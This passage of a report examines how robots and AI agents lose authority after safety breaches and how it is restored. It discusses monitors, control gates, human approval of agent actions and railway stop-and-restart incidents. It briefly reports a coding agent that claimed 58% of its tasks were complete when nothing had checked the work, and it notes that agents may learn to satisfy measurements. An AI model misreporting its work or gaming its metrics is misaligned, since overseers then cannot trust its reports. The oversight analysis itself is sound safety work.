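In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) dropped the fixed dwell time. They calculate a small region around the path in which the baseline controller is certain to bring the robot steadily closer to the path, and return control to that controller as soon as the robot enters the region. An optional hysteresis ratio makes the robot go further in first. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, a combined measure of its position and heading error must fall to 80% of the region's limit. In simulation, ratios of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 made no systematic difference, and Jäger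 and colleagues suggest that hysteresis may be unnecessary where the certified region is large.

How far ahead the decision module looked mattered much more. In 4,000 runs of a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking ahead a single time step of 0.05 seconds kept the robot within 1 metre. On a real robot with deliberately injected faults, the same setting let it stray between 5.4 and 11.4 metres. Looking ahead 0.5 seconds still led to three violations, and only 0.75 seconds kept every run within the limit.

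The equations left out wheel slip and motor delay, among other things. The proof was correct for the robot in the equations, but the setting that kept the real robot on the pavement came from trial and error. A home that buys a robot with a proven return condition should therefore ask for tests of the actual machine on the home's own floor.

With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, a learned controller drove the robot around an urban test track three times. Jäger and colleagues counted about one short intervention per run, the longest lasting 1.05 seconds, after excluding those caused by glitches at the start and end of the route. If a person had to approve each return, the robot would spend far longer waiting than recovering, and the person would probably have nothing to investigate.

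### Returning control to a fighter pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, also returns control automatically. Hobbs and colleagues call it temporarily latched because it holds a pull-up at five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. It then ends the manoeuvre at once and notifies the pilot. The pilot can also interrupt the manoeuvre at any time.

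Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions only third. This ranking helps to explain why the system returns control so quickly. A pilot who is flying low on purpose needs control back immediately, and the aircraft cannot hold a steep pull-up for long or stop while somebody investigates.

In the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list, the return of control depends on the terrain and the flight path, not on whether the pilot is conscious. The student could have received control while still unconscious, and the system would then have had to recover the aircraft from another dive. Returning control was still the right design, because the system had no better option. But the end of the manoeuvre showed only that the aircraft was no longer heading for the ground, not that the pilot was fit to fly.

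Auto GCAS also records data about every activation, so people can investigate after landing. Control can therefore return automatically in the air, and a human can still decide about the next flight. Similarly, a robot could regain control within seconds after a slip and finish its round, but still need a manager to look at the record before it starts work the next morning.

### Recovery does not remove the cause

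A return condition usually tests the machine's position, its speed and perhaps its controller's next planned action, but not why the machine left its limits. Quite different causes can lead to the same recovered state. Under automatic return, a tray robot that the carer has pushed back into its corridor would resume its round whether the map, the planner or the monitor had been at fault. If the planner was at fault and the fire door is still open, the robot would drive through it again. If the cleaner has shut the door, the robot would work normally until someone next wedged the door open, perhaps weeks later.

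Better return conditions reduce this problem. The conditions in ASTM's standard cover the behaviour of the unverified function as well as the drone's position. For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues simulate the network for ten time steps and return control to it only if none of those steps would trigger the switch. But a simulation of the next few steps can reveal only faults that matter in those steps. For example, a planner that treats open doors as routes will pass any test in a corridor where the doors are shut.

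The safety argument for Simplex depends on accurate information about the system's state, a correct model f and a working baseline controller. An internal fault can undermine any of these. A hidden cause therefore matters, because the baseline controller may not catch every repetition.

Suppose the brakes of the robot facing the wall have worn and now slow it by only 0.8 metres per second every second. From full speed it needs 1 + 2²/(2 × 0.8) = 3.5 metres to stop, but the decision module still switches at 3 metres, so the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. If it starts from rest at 4 metres, it stops in time, but about 25 centimetres closer to the wall than it should. It then backs away to 4 metres and meets the return condition, although its brakes are still worn. A return rule based on distance does not take into account the 25-centimetre shortfall, which was the evidence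 of the fault.

### Which breaches can clear automatically?

Automatic return suits breaches that are brief, understood and external. A brief breach leaves less time for the machine's surroundings to change. A breach is understood if the designers expected its cause, such as a known gap in the radio signal near the lift, and gave the monitor a way to recognise it. An external cause leaves the sensors, the brakes and the baseline controller in working order, so the safety argument still holds. After a repeated, unexplained or internal breach, the system should wait for a person to authorise its return, because at least one of these reasons no longer applies.

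Repetition is useful evidence because the monitor can count breaches without understanding them. Suppose that 5% of first breaches come from an internal fault and the rest from passing disturbances. A faulty robot has an 80% chance of another breach in the same shift, and a healthy one has a 10% chance. Each further breach then makes the odds of an internal fault eight times as high. (The figures are invented, and the calculation treats each further breach as independent of the last.)

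| Breaches in one shift | Chance of an internal fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 77% |

The cost rule from the thousand-robot example can also determine when to stop returning control automatically. Suppose the monitor and the baseline controller catch 99 of every 100 breaches, and a missed breach costs $2,000,000. Sending a faulty robot back to work then costs $20,000 on average at its next breach. If a needless suspension costs $2,000, the robot should stay suspended when the probability that it is faulty exceeds 2,000 / 22,000, or about 9%. By this rule, the robot should resume automatically after the first breach and wait for the manager after the second.

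That result depends on the protection still working. If the fault might also have disabled the baseline controller or the sensor it relies on, the 99% figure no longer applies. In the worst case, the protection catches nothing, the threshold returns to 0.1%, and the robot should wait after its first breach.

The table applies these tests to the care-home robot.

| Breach | Return | Reason |
|---|---|---|
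| Position signal drops for ten seconds near the lift | Automatic, after a short dwell time | Brief, and the designers know about the gap |
| Low sun blinds a camera until the robot turns the corner | Automatic, with a count | Brief and external |
| The same camera fails for the fourth time that morning | By a person | Repeated, so the sun may not be the cause |
| Robot drives through the open fire door | By a person | Unexplained |
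| Two distance sensors disagree, then agree again | By a person | Internal, and their agreement does not show which was wrong |
| Robot stops 25 centimetres later than it should | By a person | Internal, and it affects the baseline controller |

The sensor case resembles one on the revised 737 MAX, which keeps MCAS off for the rest of the flight if its two sensors persistently disagree. A supplier might prefer automatic return because sensors often disagree for harmless reasons. It could justify this by identifying those reasons and designing the monitor to detect them. Those cases would then belong to the understood group.

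The monitor still has to classify each breach and will sometimes get it wrong, so any breach it cannot classify should go to a person by default. The count of breaches has to be kept through a restart, or switching the robot off and on would make a third breach count as the first. The company that loses money from each suspension should need someone else's agreement to add to the automatic list, since almost any breach can be called a passing disturbance if nobody checks.

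Someone still has to approve the list in advance, as the designers of a chemical plant do when they allow an automatic restart. Advance approval is enough for a ten-second gap in a radio signal, because the manager would learn nothing more by looking at each case. But whoever approved the list could not have known why the robot would go through the fire door, so advance approval isn't enough there.

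## How do current proposals for robots and AI agents write the rule?

Several papers from 2026 propose asymmetric rules for robots and for AI agents that work in software. Most describe in detail how a system loses authority but are vaguer about how it gets authority back, and some don't specify who decides. Most are preprints, and none of the proposals is a recognised standard. Only one of the papers below reports use in production.

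The two most detailed proposals are *ARC* and *ARC-2*. Eide and Holt wrote both at Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems and would gain if others adopted the proposals. *ARC-2* reports no validation, and Eide and Holt call the lack of any test on real or simulated data its most important gap.

### A grant for one robot, one task and one site

In *ARC*, Eide and Holt propose checking a robot in three layers. A laboratory or benchmark group tests the AI model on physical safety, an independent body certifies the abilities of the complete robot, and Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA) governs what the robot may do. LEA classifies grants of permission, each of which lets one identified robot do one class of task at one site. The same robot might therefore carry boxes alone in a warehouse but need supervision to carry trays in a care home.

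Separate grants make narrow suspensions possible. If the care-home robot also delivers laundry under a second grant, a fault in how it handles trays need not stop the laundry deliveries. Worn brakes should stop both tasks, but ARC has no rule for when a suspension spreads from one grant to another.

Each grant sets an autonomy level. At A0 a person operates the robot remotely. At A5 it would work without supervision or limits, and LEA deliberately provides no way to qualify for A5. Other settings can cap the level. A robot that physically helps people cannot go above A2 and needs live supervision. One that learns on site cannot go above A3, because its behaviour may change after the home has approved it. Evidence from easier surroundings does not carry over to harder ones, so a good record in a care home does not count towards a grant for a private house.

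In Eide and Holt's example of a meal round, the robot starts at A2 (supervised) and aims for A3 (conditional autonomy). Its grant is provisional until it has worked enough supervised hours, and then becomes earned. The grant can later be suspended or revoked.

### Losing a level

An earned grant lasts only while the robot meets its maintenance conditions. If the robot stops meeting them, the grant is suspended and drops one autonomy level "without requiring a human decision". The meal robot would fall from A3 to A2.

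This leaves unclear whether the robot may keep carrying trays under supervision at A2, or must stop until someone lifts the suspension and then resume at A2. The difference matters because supervised work burdens a home much less than a stationary robot does, and under the rule used earlier, a less burdensome response can rest on weaker evidence of a fault.

Incidents have their own automatic responses:

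| Grade | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Procedural deviation without injury | The operator logs it, and it counts against the robot's record |
| S2 | Minor injury or near miss | Suspension |
| S3 | Injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person | Revocation and mandatory reporting |

Nearly every resident of a care home is vulnerable, so a robot that bruises a resident loses its grant, but it is only suspended if it causes the same bruise to a carer.

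The response is automatic once the incident has a grade, but grading often takes judgement. A force sensor can register a collision, but a person has to judge whether the robot caused a bruise that a nurse finds at bedtime, or whether a wobble beside a wheelchair was a near miss. A carer who knows that an S2 will take the robot away for the afternoon may well record an S1, so the suspension again depends on a human decision. A home could avoid this by suspending the robot on any report of a possible S2 and having the manager correct the grade afterwards.

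When something unexpected happens, LEA also requires the robot to secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait for someone to intervene. Skipping these steps counts against the robot even if the problem resolves itself. This rule is sensible because squeezing past one wheelchair by luck is no evidence that the robot can get past the next.

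ARC does not specify who lifts a suspension. The site operator and a named responsible person apply for the first grant, subject to any outside oversight. A robot cannot graduate with an "unresolved" S2 incident, so somebody must resolve these incidents, and the obvious candidates are the same two parties. That would leave the decision with the organisation that is paying carers to push trolleys while the robot is suspended, whereas a reactor that exceeds a safety limit needs an outside body's permission to restart. Eide and Holt set 30 November 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft standard, LEA-1:2026.

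### What 400 hours can show

To graduate from provisional to earned at A3, the meal robot would need all of the following:

- at least 400 supervised hours in that class of task at the site;
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours for which the robot's behaviour was responsible;
- a score of at least 98% for following the fallback steps;
- no unresolved incident graded S2 or S3.

Eide and Holt propose these figures and say they should be revised using deployment data. The figures are still worth testing, because they are less demanding than they look.

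A rate of 0.25 per 100 hours is one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that completes exactly 400 hours therefore passes with no interventions or one, and fails with two. Suppose interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, and let m be the number expected in 400 hours. The chance of no interventions is e^(−m) and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m), so the chance of passing is:

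(1 + m) × e^(−m)

| True interventions per 100 hours | Expected in 400 hours (m) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 9% |

A robot that needs help twice as often as the limit allows would still pass about 40% of the time, while one exactly at the limit would fail about 25% of the time.

Even 400 hours without an intervention would show, at 95% confidence, only that the robot's true rate is below about 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, three times the limit. At a true rate of 0.75, the robot would still have a 5% chance of completing those hours without an intervention. To show that the rate is below the limit of 0.25, it needs about 1,200 hours without an intervention, or about 1,900 hours if it has one.

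With three one-hour meal rounds a day, a robot takes about four and a half months to complete 400 hours and thirteen months to complete 1,200. A home can hardly pay a carer to walk beside a tray robot for thirteen months, so there is a practical case for the lower figure. Pooling the hours of three identical robots would let the home reach the required total sooner, but ARC does not specify whether another robot's hours count towards a grant.

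The fallback score has the same weakness. With fewer than 50 unexpected events, one mistake puts the robot below 98%. The robot would need to handle 149 events without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it follows the steps at least 98% of the time. A robot in a quiet corridor may not encounter that many in a year.

Graduating too early is less serious if the robot loses its level promptly when it does badly, but chance can also cause demotions. If the maintenance conditions used the same limit over 400 hours, a good robot with a true rate of 0.1 would fail in about 6% of such periods even though nothing had changed. Whoever reviews the suspension should know this, because a search for the cause of a random cluster may find nothing or something irrelevant.

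The intervention rate also depends on the supervisor. If the carer spends the round looking at her phone, she will not intervene at all.

### Four kinds of trigger

ARC covers how a robot qualifies for its grant, and *ARC-2* covers how a home keeps track of it afterwards. The second paper expands LEA as "Layered Envelope Authorization". Instead of using LEA's incident grades, Eide and Holt base the response on how far the robot is from a certified region, the range of conditions and behaviour in which testers approved it. A monitor would estimate this distance from several indirect measures of the AI model, the robot's abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings.

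Four layers of triggers decide what happens when those measures change. The care-home examples in the table are illustrations.

| Layer | Trigger | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision, excessive force or sudden exit from the ODD | Safe transition, with an immediate stop if necessary | Robot drives through the fire door |
| 2 | Extreme loss of a single ability | Immediate narrowing of permission, then re-evaluation | Robot stops recognising people |
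| 3 | Large, fast-growing deviations in several subsystems together | Narrowing and re-evaluation first, then suspension or revocation | Steering, braking and obstacle detection all worsen in one week |
| 4 | A change in a risk-weighted score of all the measures | Closer monitoring, a smaller scope or more supervision | Rounds get slower and need more corrections |

Eide and Holt call the third kind a behavioural spiral. It requires deviations that are large, growing fast and affecting several subsystems, all at the same time. The second layer exists because this trigger alone would not stop a robot whose brakes failed suddenly while everything else worked, since only one subsystem would have changed.

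They also object to counting the three conditions as votes, because size and speed measure how serious a deviation is, while correlation shows whether the parts are failing together. Two trivial faults that appear together can matter less than one serious fault.

The third layer responds in stages. The robot's permission first narrows while evaluators test it again. If the deviation continues during the tests, the robot loses its permission until they have investigated. If only retraining or new hardware could fix the problem, they revoke the permission. A robot that is getting worse therefore keeps working under tighter limits for a while, which is easier to defend when it carries trays than when it lifts patients.

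For the fourth layer, designers would set the threshold by its average run length, the average time a healthy system runs before a false alarm. If the monitor checks a tray robot once an hour and the average run length is 500 checks, a healthy robot triggers a false alarm every 500 hours on average. That rate would be tolerable if each alarm led to a closer look at the log, but not if it took the robot out of service for a week.

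ARC-2 treats a gradual change in the surroundings differently. Suppose builders lay a glossy floor in the home one corridor at a time, and each new stretch confuses the robot's distance sensors a little more. Eide and Holt argue that the tests that justified the robot's approval no longer match the building, though the robot itself has not degraded. They therefore recommend certifying it again or revising its ODD, "rather than authority contraction".

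They are right about the eventual remedy, but the rule leaves a gap until then. A resident is no safer when the floor has changed than when the robot has. If the approval rested on tests in conditions that no longer hold, it is hard to see why the robot should keep its full permission during the review. The home could narrow the permission until the review ends without treating the robot as faulty.

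### One bad reading

Eide and Holt would limit each robot's authority by its worst verified performance rather than its average, because an average can hide a dangerous failure. They compare a robot that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once dropped to 0.20 with another that scores 0.60 every time.

Taken literally, that rule would eventually take away every robot's authority to work, even if the robot never got worse. The worst score on record can only stay the same or fall, and sooner or later a dirty sensor or a careless evaluator will produce a false low score. If a monitor scores the robot once a day and one score in 1,000 is far too low, the chance of at least one false low score is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%, in the first year and 84% over five years. This is Eide and Holt's first argument for having a way to clear the record and restore authority.

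The proposed remedy is to quarantine a single low score. The score limits the robot's authority only if another reading confirms it or someone establishes that it was not a measurement error.

ARC-2 doesn't specify how long the monitor should wait for the second reading, and how well quarantine works depends on that wait. If a second low score at any time counts as confirmation, the example robot still has a 54% chance of a false limit within five years. If the second low score must come the next day, the chance falls to about 0.2%. However, a one-day window would also miss most intermittent faults. A real fault that shows up on one day in 20 would usually be absent the next day, so the monitor would discard the first reading as noise.

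Inspecting the sensor, the other route to confirmation, is therefore important because it lets someone check a low score without waiting for the robot to fail again.

Quarantine seems to conflict with the second trigger layer, where an extreme loss of one ability immediately narrows what the robot is permitted to do. The two are compatible if a single extreme reading can restrict the robot for the day but must be confirmed before it lowers the robot's lasting limit. ARC-2 would be clearer if it included this distinction.

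After a robot passes certification again, its old worst score no longer limits it, but the new tests must cover every confirmed failure that led to the recertification. A robot that lost its grant by driving through an open fire door would have to be tested with an open fire door, and good results elsewhere could not make up for failing that test.

### The way back

Eide and Holt's second argument is that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have more reason to avoid detection than to fix the fault. They give no data, but the argument is plausible, particularly under LEA, where many near misses would come to light only if staff reported them.

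Temporary suspensions can also discourage honest reporting. If reinstating a robot takes six weeks, a short-staffed home has a reason to call a near miss a procedural slip. Each added reinstatement step may therefore reduce honest reporting, and a designer should weigh that against the benefit of the extra checking.

ARC-2's recovery pathway has four steps:

1. In shadow mode, a person confirms every consequential action before the robot carries it out.
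2. In a supervised trial, the robot works under full human oversight for a set period and a set list of tasks.
3. An audit examines the record, establishes the root cause and confirms the remedy before the robot regains its authority.
4. A robot whose grant was revoked must also pass the full certification again.

(In the retraining experiments described earlier, "shadow mode" meant that the machine did not carry out the network's proposals at all.)

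The order is odd because the robot goes back to work, under close control, before anybody has to know why it failed. After Salem, American reactor operators had to look for the cause first. A supervised trial can help to reproduce an intermittent fault, but the supervisor will do better with some idea of what to watch for. Step 4 has a similar problem if a revoked robot must go through the steps in sequence, because it would work among residents before passing its tests.

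The pathway also makes little allowance for small problems. If the robot lost its permission because nobody had updated its map after the home approved the dementia wing, the manager could correct the map and sign within the hour. ARC-2 adjusts its response to how serious the trigger is, but only the last step of recovery depends on how much permission the robot lost.

The audit could be a large job. Eide and Holt calculate that one reading a second over five years produces about 150 million log entries for each measure. No manager will read that many, so her decision will depend on whoever summarises them.

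ARC-2 requires a home to specify who may take over from a robot in the middle of a task, but for restoration it requires only an audit and names no role to sign off. A completed audit is evidence for a documented human authorisation, but it does not replace a named person's decision.

A robot gains more authority than it had before through a separate process. If it beats its certified scores, it may have improved, but it may also have had easier tasks, learned to satisfy the measurements, or got worse at something nobody measures. A long run of good results therefore only makes it eligible for a review, in which a "designated oversight body" has to confirm that the improvement is real and will hold in other conditions.

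### Rules for software agents

Other papers apply similar rules to agents that draft documents, write code, place trades or repair networks. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns a professional's methods and earns autonomy one skill at a time. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) sets out working rules for teams that share projects with AI. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes autonomy levels for coding agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a method for recalculating what an agent may do as the evidence about it changes. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's network.

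| Proposal | What reduces authority | Who may restore it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Eide and Holt) | Failed maintenance conditions, or an S2 or S3 incident | Not named | Not stated for a suspension |
| ARC-2 (Eide and Holt) | Four layers of triggers | Not named | Root cause, confirmed remedy and audit; new certification after revocation |
| Weber and Taneja | Too many human corrections, or inputs too unlike the familiar ones | A person, in a recorded authorisation | A low and falling correction rate, with a quality score where one exists |
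| Bara | A critical error, two cycles with too many errors, too little capacity for checking, or any team member's decision | The team, at its review meeting | Three to eight cycles with few errors and no critical ones |
| Khan and Kumar K S | A measure that passes its threshold | Not named | Results that meet the conditions for the level |
| Shajari | Evidence that expires or no longer fits the conditions | Automatic, unless policy requires a person | Valid evidence that fits current conditions |
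| Malik | Too many failures; repeated human overrides prompt a review | Automatic | Sustained good results on every measure |

All seven proposals reduce authority automatically or allow anyone to reduce it quickly. They differ much more in how they restore it, and the last two follow an asymmetric rule only if someone adds a human approval.

One of those two is the only system in production. Malik reports that his agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents by themselves, and that fewer than 5% of their repairs are unnecessary, none of which affected customers. These are the operator's own figures, without case counts, and they do not isolate the effect of automatic promotion. Network repair also suits automatic promotion unusually well. Similar incidents recur often enough to give a useful success rate, and Malik's agents can undo a mistake because they save a device's settings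 before changing them. In a care home, there are few incidents to learn from and an injury cannot be undone.

Weber and Taneja write the return condition most precisely. They divide the agent's work on a skill into windows of equal size and calculate the share of outputs that a person had to correct, ρ. To move up a level, or to return to one it has lost, the agent must meet these conditions:

- ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier;
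- ρ is no higher than a fixed ceiling;
- enough of the outputs pass a quality score, if a validated one exists;
- a person records a new authorisation.

With a ceiling of 5%, an agent whose correction rates were 12%, 8%, 5% and 3% in successive windows could return, if its quality score was also high enough and the person approved. But an agent with no corrections in any window could not, because its rate could not fall below zero. The rule could therefore stop an agent from regaining a level it lost because its inputs had become unfamiliar, even though its work was still faultless. Allowing equal rates when both are below the ceiling would fix this.

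The correction rate that triggers automatic demotion may be least reliable where the agent has the most freedom. At the highest level, people look at the agent's work only when an exception arises, so they may correct less of it simply because they see less of it. Weber and Taneja also propose a second trigger, for unfamiliar inputs, and want reviewers monitored too. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with another AI model as the judge, and did not test demotion or return.

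Bara relies more on people. Any team member can demote the AI on a task without formal approval. The AI also loses autonomy when the team has no time to check its work, even if the work has been good. The three steps of promotion take at least three, five and eight cycles respectively. If a cycle is a two-week sprint, as in his example, an agent that drops one level from the top needs at least 16 weeks to return.

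A team that knows reinstatement will be slow may hesitate to demote a system. In Bara's fictional example, a faulty test slips past the sampling checks, and the team raises the share it samples from 15% to 25% instead of lowering the system's level. That may be the better decision, but it shows how slow reinstatement can discourage demotion. Bara proposes making demotion routine and free of stigma, which addresses the same incentive to conceal that worries Eide and Holt. He has not tested the rules in a working team.

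A demotion is less disruptive if the older method is still running. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, a second paper, Weber and Taneja (2026) let an agent turn a task it repeats often into a fixed script, while the slower reasoning method continues to handle unusual requests. If the script malfunctions, the system returns its work to the slower method without anyone's approval. A person must approve each promotion, and the system first checks that the fallback method still works. The care-home equivalent would be to keep the trolleys and a rota for pushing them, even after months without a suspension.

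### What counts as evidence of a repair

An agent's own report that it has fixed a problem is weak evidence for reinstating it. Khan and Kumar K S examined 45 sessions in which a coding agent worked for a developer. The agent marked 322 tasks as complete after editing code. In 186 (58%), nothing had checked the work between the edit and the claim. The sample covers one developer and one product, so the rate may differ a lot elsewhere.

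The prototype can detect that a check ran, but not yet whether the code passed it, so it counts a failed test as proof. It also only observes agents, and the part that would demote them does not exist yet.

Weber and Taneja found a related weakness when they tested their scripts on database queries. The guard that decides which requests a script may handle wrongly accepted 2.6% of naturally reworded requests, and 26% of those near the edge of the script's range. One approval check compares a script's steps with those of the slower method. It could not have caught 11 of 13 such failures at any setting, because it records which tools a script uses but not the values it gives them. A robot could similarly take every approved step in the right order and still deliver the tray to the wrong room.

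Authority can also change between an approval and the action it allows. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order, which then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent. Shajari numbers each state of the agent's authority, so the order was approved under number 41, but the current number is now 42. A checkpoint compares the numbers just before the trade and rejects the order, so the agent has to request approval again. Without such a check, a suspended agent could keep using permissions it got earlier. For example, a tray robot suspended at 11:59 could still set out at noon because the kitchen's schedule listed the trip as approved. Shajari tested the mechanism only with a simulated broker.

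### A gate in simulation

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a control layer that sits between a robot's planner and the machinery that carries out its plans. The planner can only make requests, which the layer allows, changes (by lowering the speed, for example), refuses or passes to a person. Requests that it refuses or passes to a person do not reach the robot. In the logs of their simulated trials, Qin and colleagues found no request that had reached the robot without clearing both of the layer's checks.

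The gate could not be bypassed, but it was not always right. It stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions and presumably let the rest through by mistake.

The layer also monitors the robot while it works, and detected 61.3% of the violations that occurred then. This figure is weak evidence about real monitors, because Qin and colleagues set the monitor's chance of noticing a violation at 30, 50, 70 or 90%, depending on the surroundings, which averages 60%. The detection rate was slightly higher, probably because a violation missed at first could last long enough for the monitor to get another chance to notice it. When they raised the monitor's chance of noticing a violation from 0 to 100%, the detection rate rose from 0 to 96.4%.

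After conditions had changed, the robot carried on unsafely in every case without the layer and in 22.2% of cases with it.

In this design, a home can require a person's approval before an action, or only when the layer passes a request on. Approving an action is a smaller decision than reinstating a robot. A simulation can test only the mechanical part of either decision, such as whether the software holds a request until an approval arrives. It cannot show whether a person would approve the right requests, because nobody in a simulation has to start a lunch round or, like the staff at Salem, overlooks the evidence in a printout.

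## Does human authorisation work in practice?

Human-authorised reinstatement can fail when people restart a machine without permission, sign without looking at the evidence, or fall behind because many machines have stopped at once. What is known about these failures comes mostly from trains, coding agents and driverless taxis, where people usually approve a single movement or action. Returning a suspended system to service is a bigger decision, so the figures below apply only roughly.

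### Reset and continue

At about 13,000 signals on Britain's railways, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) stops a train that passes a red light, whether or not the driver reacts. Transmitters between the rails trigger the brakes, and others placed before the signal do the same if the train approaches too fast. After passing a red signal, the driver must call the signaller, who controls the signals and points in the area, and may move again only with the signaller's permission. As under the asymmetric rule, the stop is automatic and the restart needs a human decision. However, the signaller mainly decides whether the line is clear, not whether the train and its driver are fit to continue.

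Some drivers restart without calling, which the industry calls "reset and continue". The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), an industry draft, counts 41 such events up to the end of 2014, among 929 red-signal overruns in which TPWS had stopped a train without any action by its driver. That is about 4.4%, or three or four events a year.

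*Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes an incident on 18 August 2006. A driver stopped his empty freight train at Purley too close to his signal to see it from his seat. He took the next platform's green signal for his own and set off. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) stopped the train 35 metres past the red signal. Meanwhile, a passenger train had begun to move along the next platform towards a conflicting route, but its driver noticed the danger and stopped before leaving the platform.

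The freight driver assumed that TPWS had braked by mistake, as he believed it had done twice before at Purley. He could also see more green signals ahead. He took his key out of the cab desk, put it back in, and drove on less than a minute after stopping, without calling the signaller. His train ran through points set for another route and damaged them. The signaller had no direct radio link to the locomotive, so he turned the next available signal red. The driver stopped there, 1.5 kilometres past the signal he had missed, and learned of his mistake by telephone.

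The driver restarted the locomotive in about 30 seconds by removing the key, and other freight drivers did the same. This was like switching a suspended robot off and on again. But even the approved procedure did not physically stop a driver from leaving without permission. Once he had pressed a button to acknowledge the stop, the brakes released about a minute after they had come on, even if he had not spoken to anyone.

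Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a refusal without blocking the action, from an effective gate, which connects the decision to a point of enforcement. TPWS enforced the stop through the brakes, but only the rule book required the driver to call the signaller. A stronger design would hold the brakes on until the signaller sent a release, but it would strand a train whenever the radio failed. At Purley in 2006, the signaller could not speak directly to the freight driver.

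### One light for three causes

A driver whose brakes come on unexpectedly needs to know why. On the older TPWS panel, the same red light flashes whether the train has passed a red signal, the train has approached something too fast, or the driver has been slow to acknowledge a warning horn. No separate alarm sounds when a train passes a red signal. In some cabs the panel is also outside the driver's main field of view.

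Most drivers would have encountered the less serious causes more often. TPWS is also fitted at speed restrictions and at the buffers at the end of the line, where it sometimes stopped trains that were only 1 or 2 mph too fast. Drivers who felt in full control found these stops frustrating, and some suspected that engineers had put the transmitters in the wrong place.

Reporting a stop meant an immediate call, a written report and perhaps disciplinary action. As RAIB notes, the industry's safety body estimated that TPWS applied the brakes about three times as often as drivers correctly reported. It also estimated that reset and continue lost the railway a safety benefit equal to 13% of the remaining risk from red-signal overruns. A small share of restarts can therefore account for a larger share of the risk, because a driver who restarts may be heading towards another train.

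The industry tried to reduce needless stops by adjusting the speed settings at buffers and asking to remove about 40% of the equipment at speed restrictions. In 2015 the Train Protection Strategy Group also rejected stricter speed settings for trains with weaker brakes, partly because more stops might make drivers lose faith in TPWS and reset it more often. False alarms from a robot's monitor could likewise make staff lose trust in the monitor.

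The remedy in the cab was a panel with three indicator lights. RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)* records a 2007–2009 project to develop panels that help drivers work out why the brakes came on. After Purley, RAIB had recommended that the panel specifically identify a red-signal overrun, if reasonably practicable, and that the standards prevent drivers from resetting TPWS with the key.

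New trains had to have the three-light panel, since including it cost almost nothing extra. Existing trains did not, because an industry working group judged that refitting them was not reasonably practicable given the cost, and left each company to decide. The draft strategy gave about £2.4 million a year as the reasonable amount to spend on removing all the remaining collision and derailment risk that TPWS could influence. This covered the whole network and every cause, although the estimate allowed for only a nominal amount of reset and continue. The companies relied on training instead of refitting, and the strategy included a request that they look at the costs again.

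The decision is defensible on those figures, but it left the ambiguous light in cabs whose drivers had learned to distrust it. A care home can avoid the same expense by deciding what the display will show before it buys the robot. The same screen can show "Left approved area through fire door" instead of "navigation fault".

A clearer light might not have stopped the driver at Purley, who was sure he had a green signal and could have dismissed the new light as another false alarm. Blocking the key reset would have helped more, because waiting would have given him time to look at the points ahead.

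### Permission from the wrong person

On the evening of 8 April 2018, a train driver at Bethnal Green, in London, saw a red signal late and braked hard. TPWS triggered three seconds later, and the train passed the signal by about two metres. The driver knew why he had stopped. The safety digest *Operational incident following signal passed at danger, Bethnal Green, 8 April 2018* (2018) describes what happened next.

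The signaller called the driver and filled in the official form with him, which took nearly nine minutes. He then told the driver to stay where he was. A few minutes later, at the train company's request, he asked the driver to call its control office. The controller there asked how the driver was feeling, then gave him "authority" to continue to the next station. Under the rule book, only the signaller or someone in one of two other railway roles could authorise the move, and the controller held none of these roles.

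The signaller knew nothing of this and had sent another train across the line ahead. The first train set off 15 seconds before the other had cleared its path. The signaller saw it moving on his screen and broadcast an emergency stop, and the first train's driver stopped just short of a junction. The other driver did not answer because his radio had stopped working.

The controller gave the instruction because he was worried about the driver and the passengers, who might have started climbing out of the stranded train. He had discussed it with an on-call manager, who agreed. But neither of them could see the train crossing ahead, so the manager's agreement added no information. The driver thought that the signaller had handed him over to the control office and that he should follow its instructions.

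The form recorded the overrun in detail but contained no decision to let the train move. A home could make the same mistake with a suspended robot if a carer logs the incident properly, then calls the supplier's helpdesk and is told the robot can be restarted. To prevent this, the robot could accept a release only from the manager's account, and the incident form could end with a line such as "Not released until the facilities manager signs here".

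### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

The right person can sign without looking at the evidence, as the missed printout at Salem showed. Some of the clearest measurements of this problem now come from coding agents, because they ask for permission so often. The risk is a form of automation bias, the tendency to check an automated system's proposals less than they deserve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved.

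Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier, which judges each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
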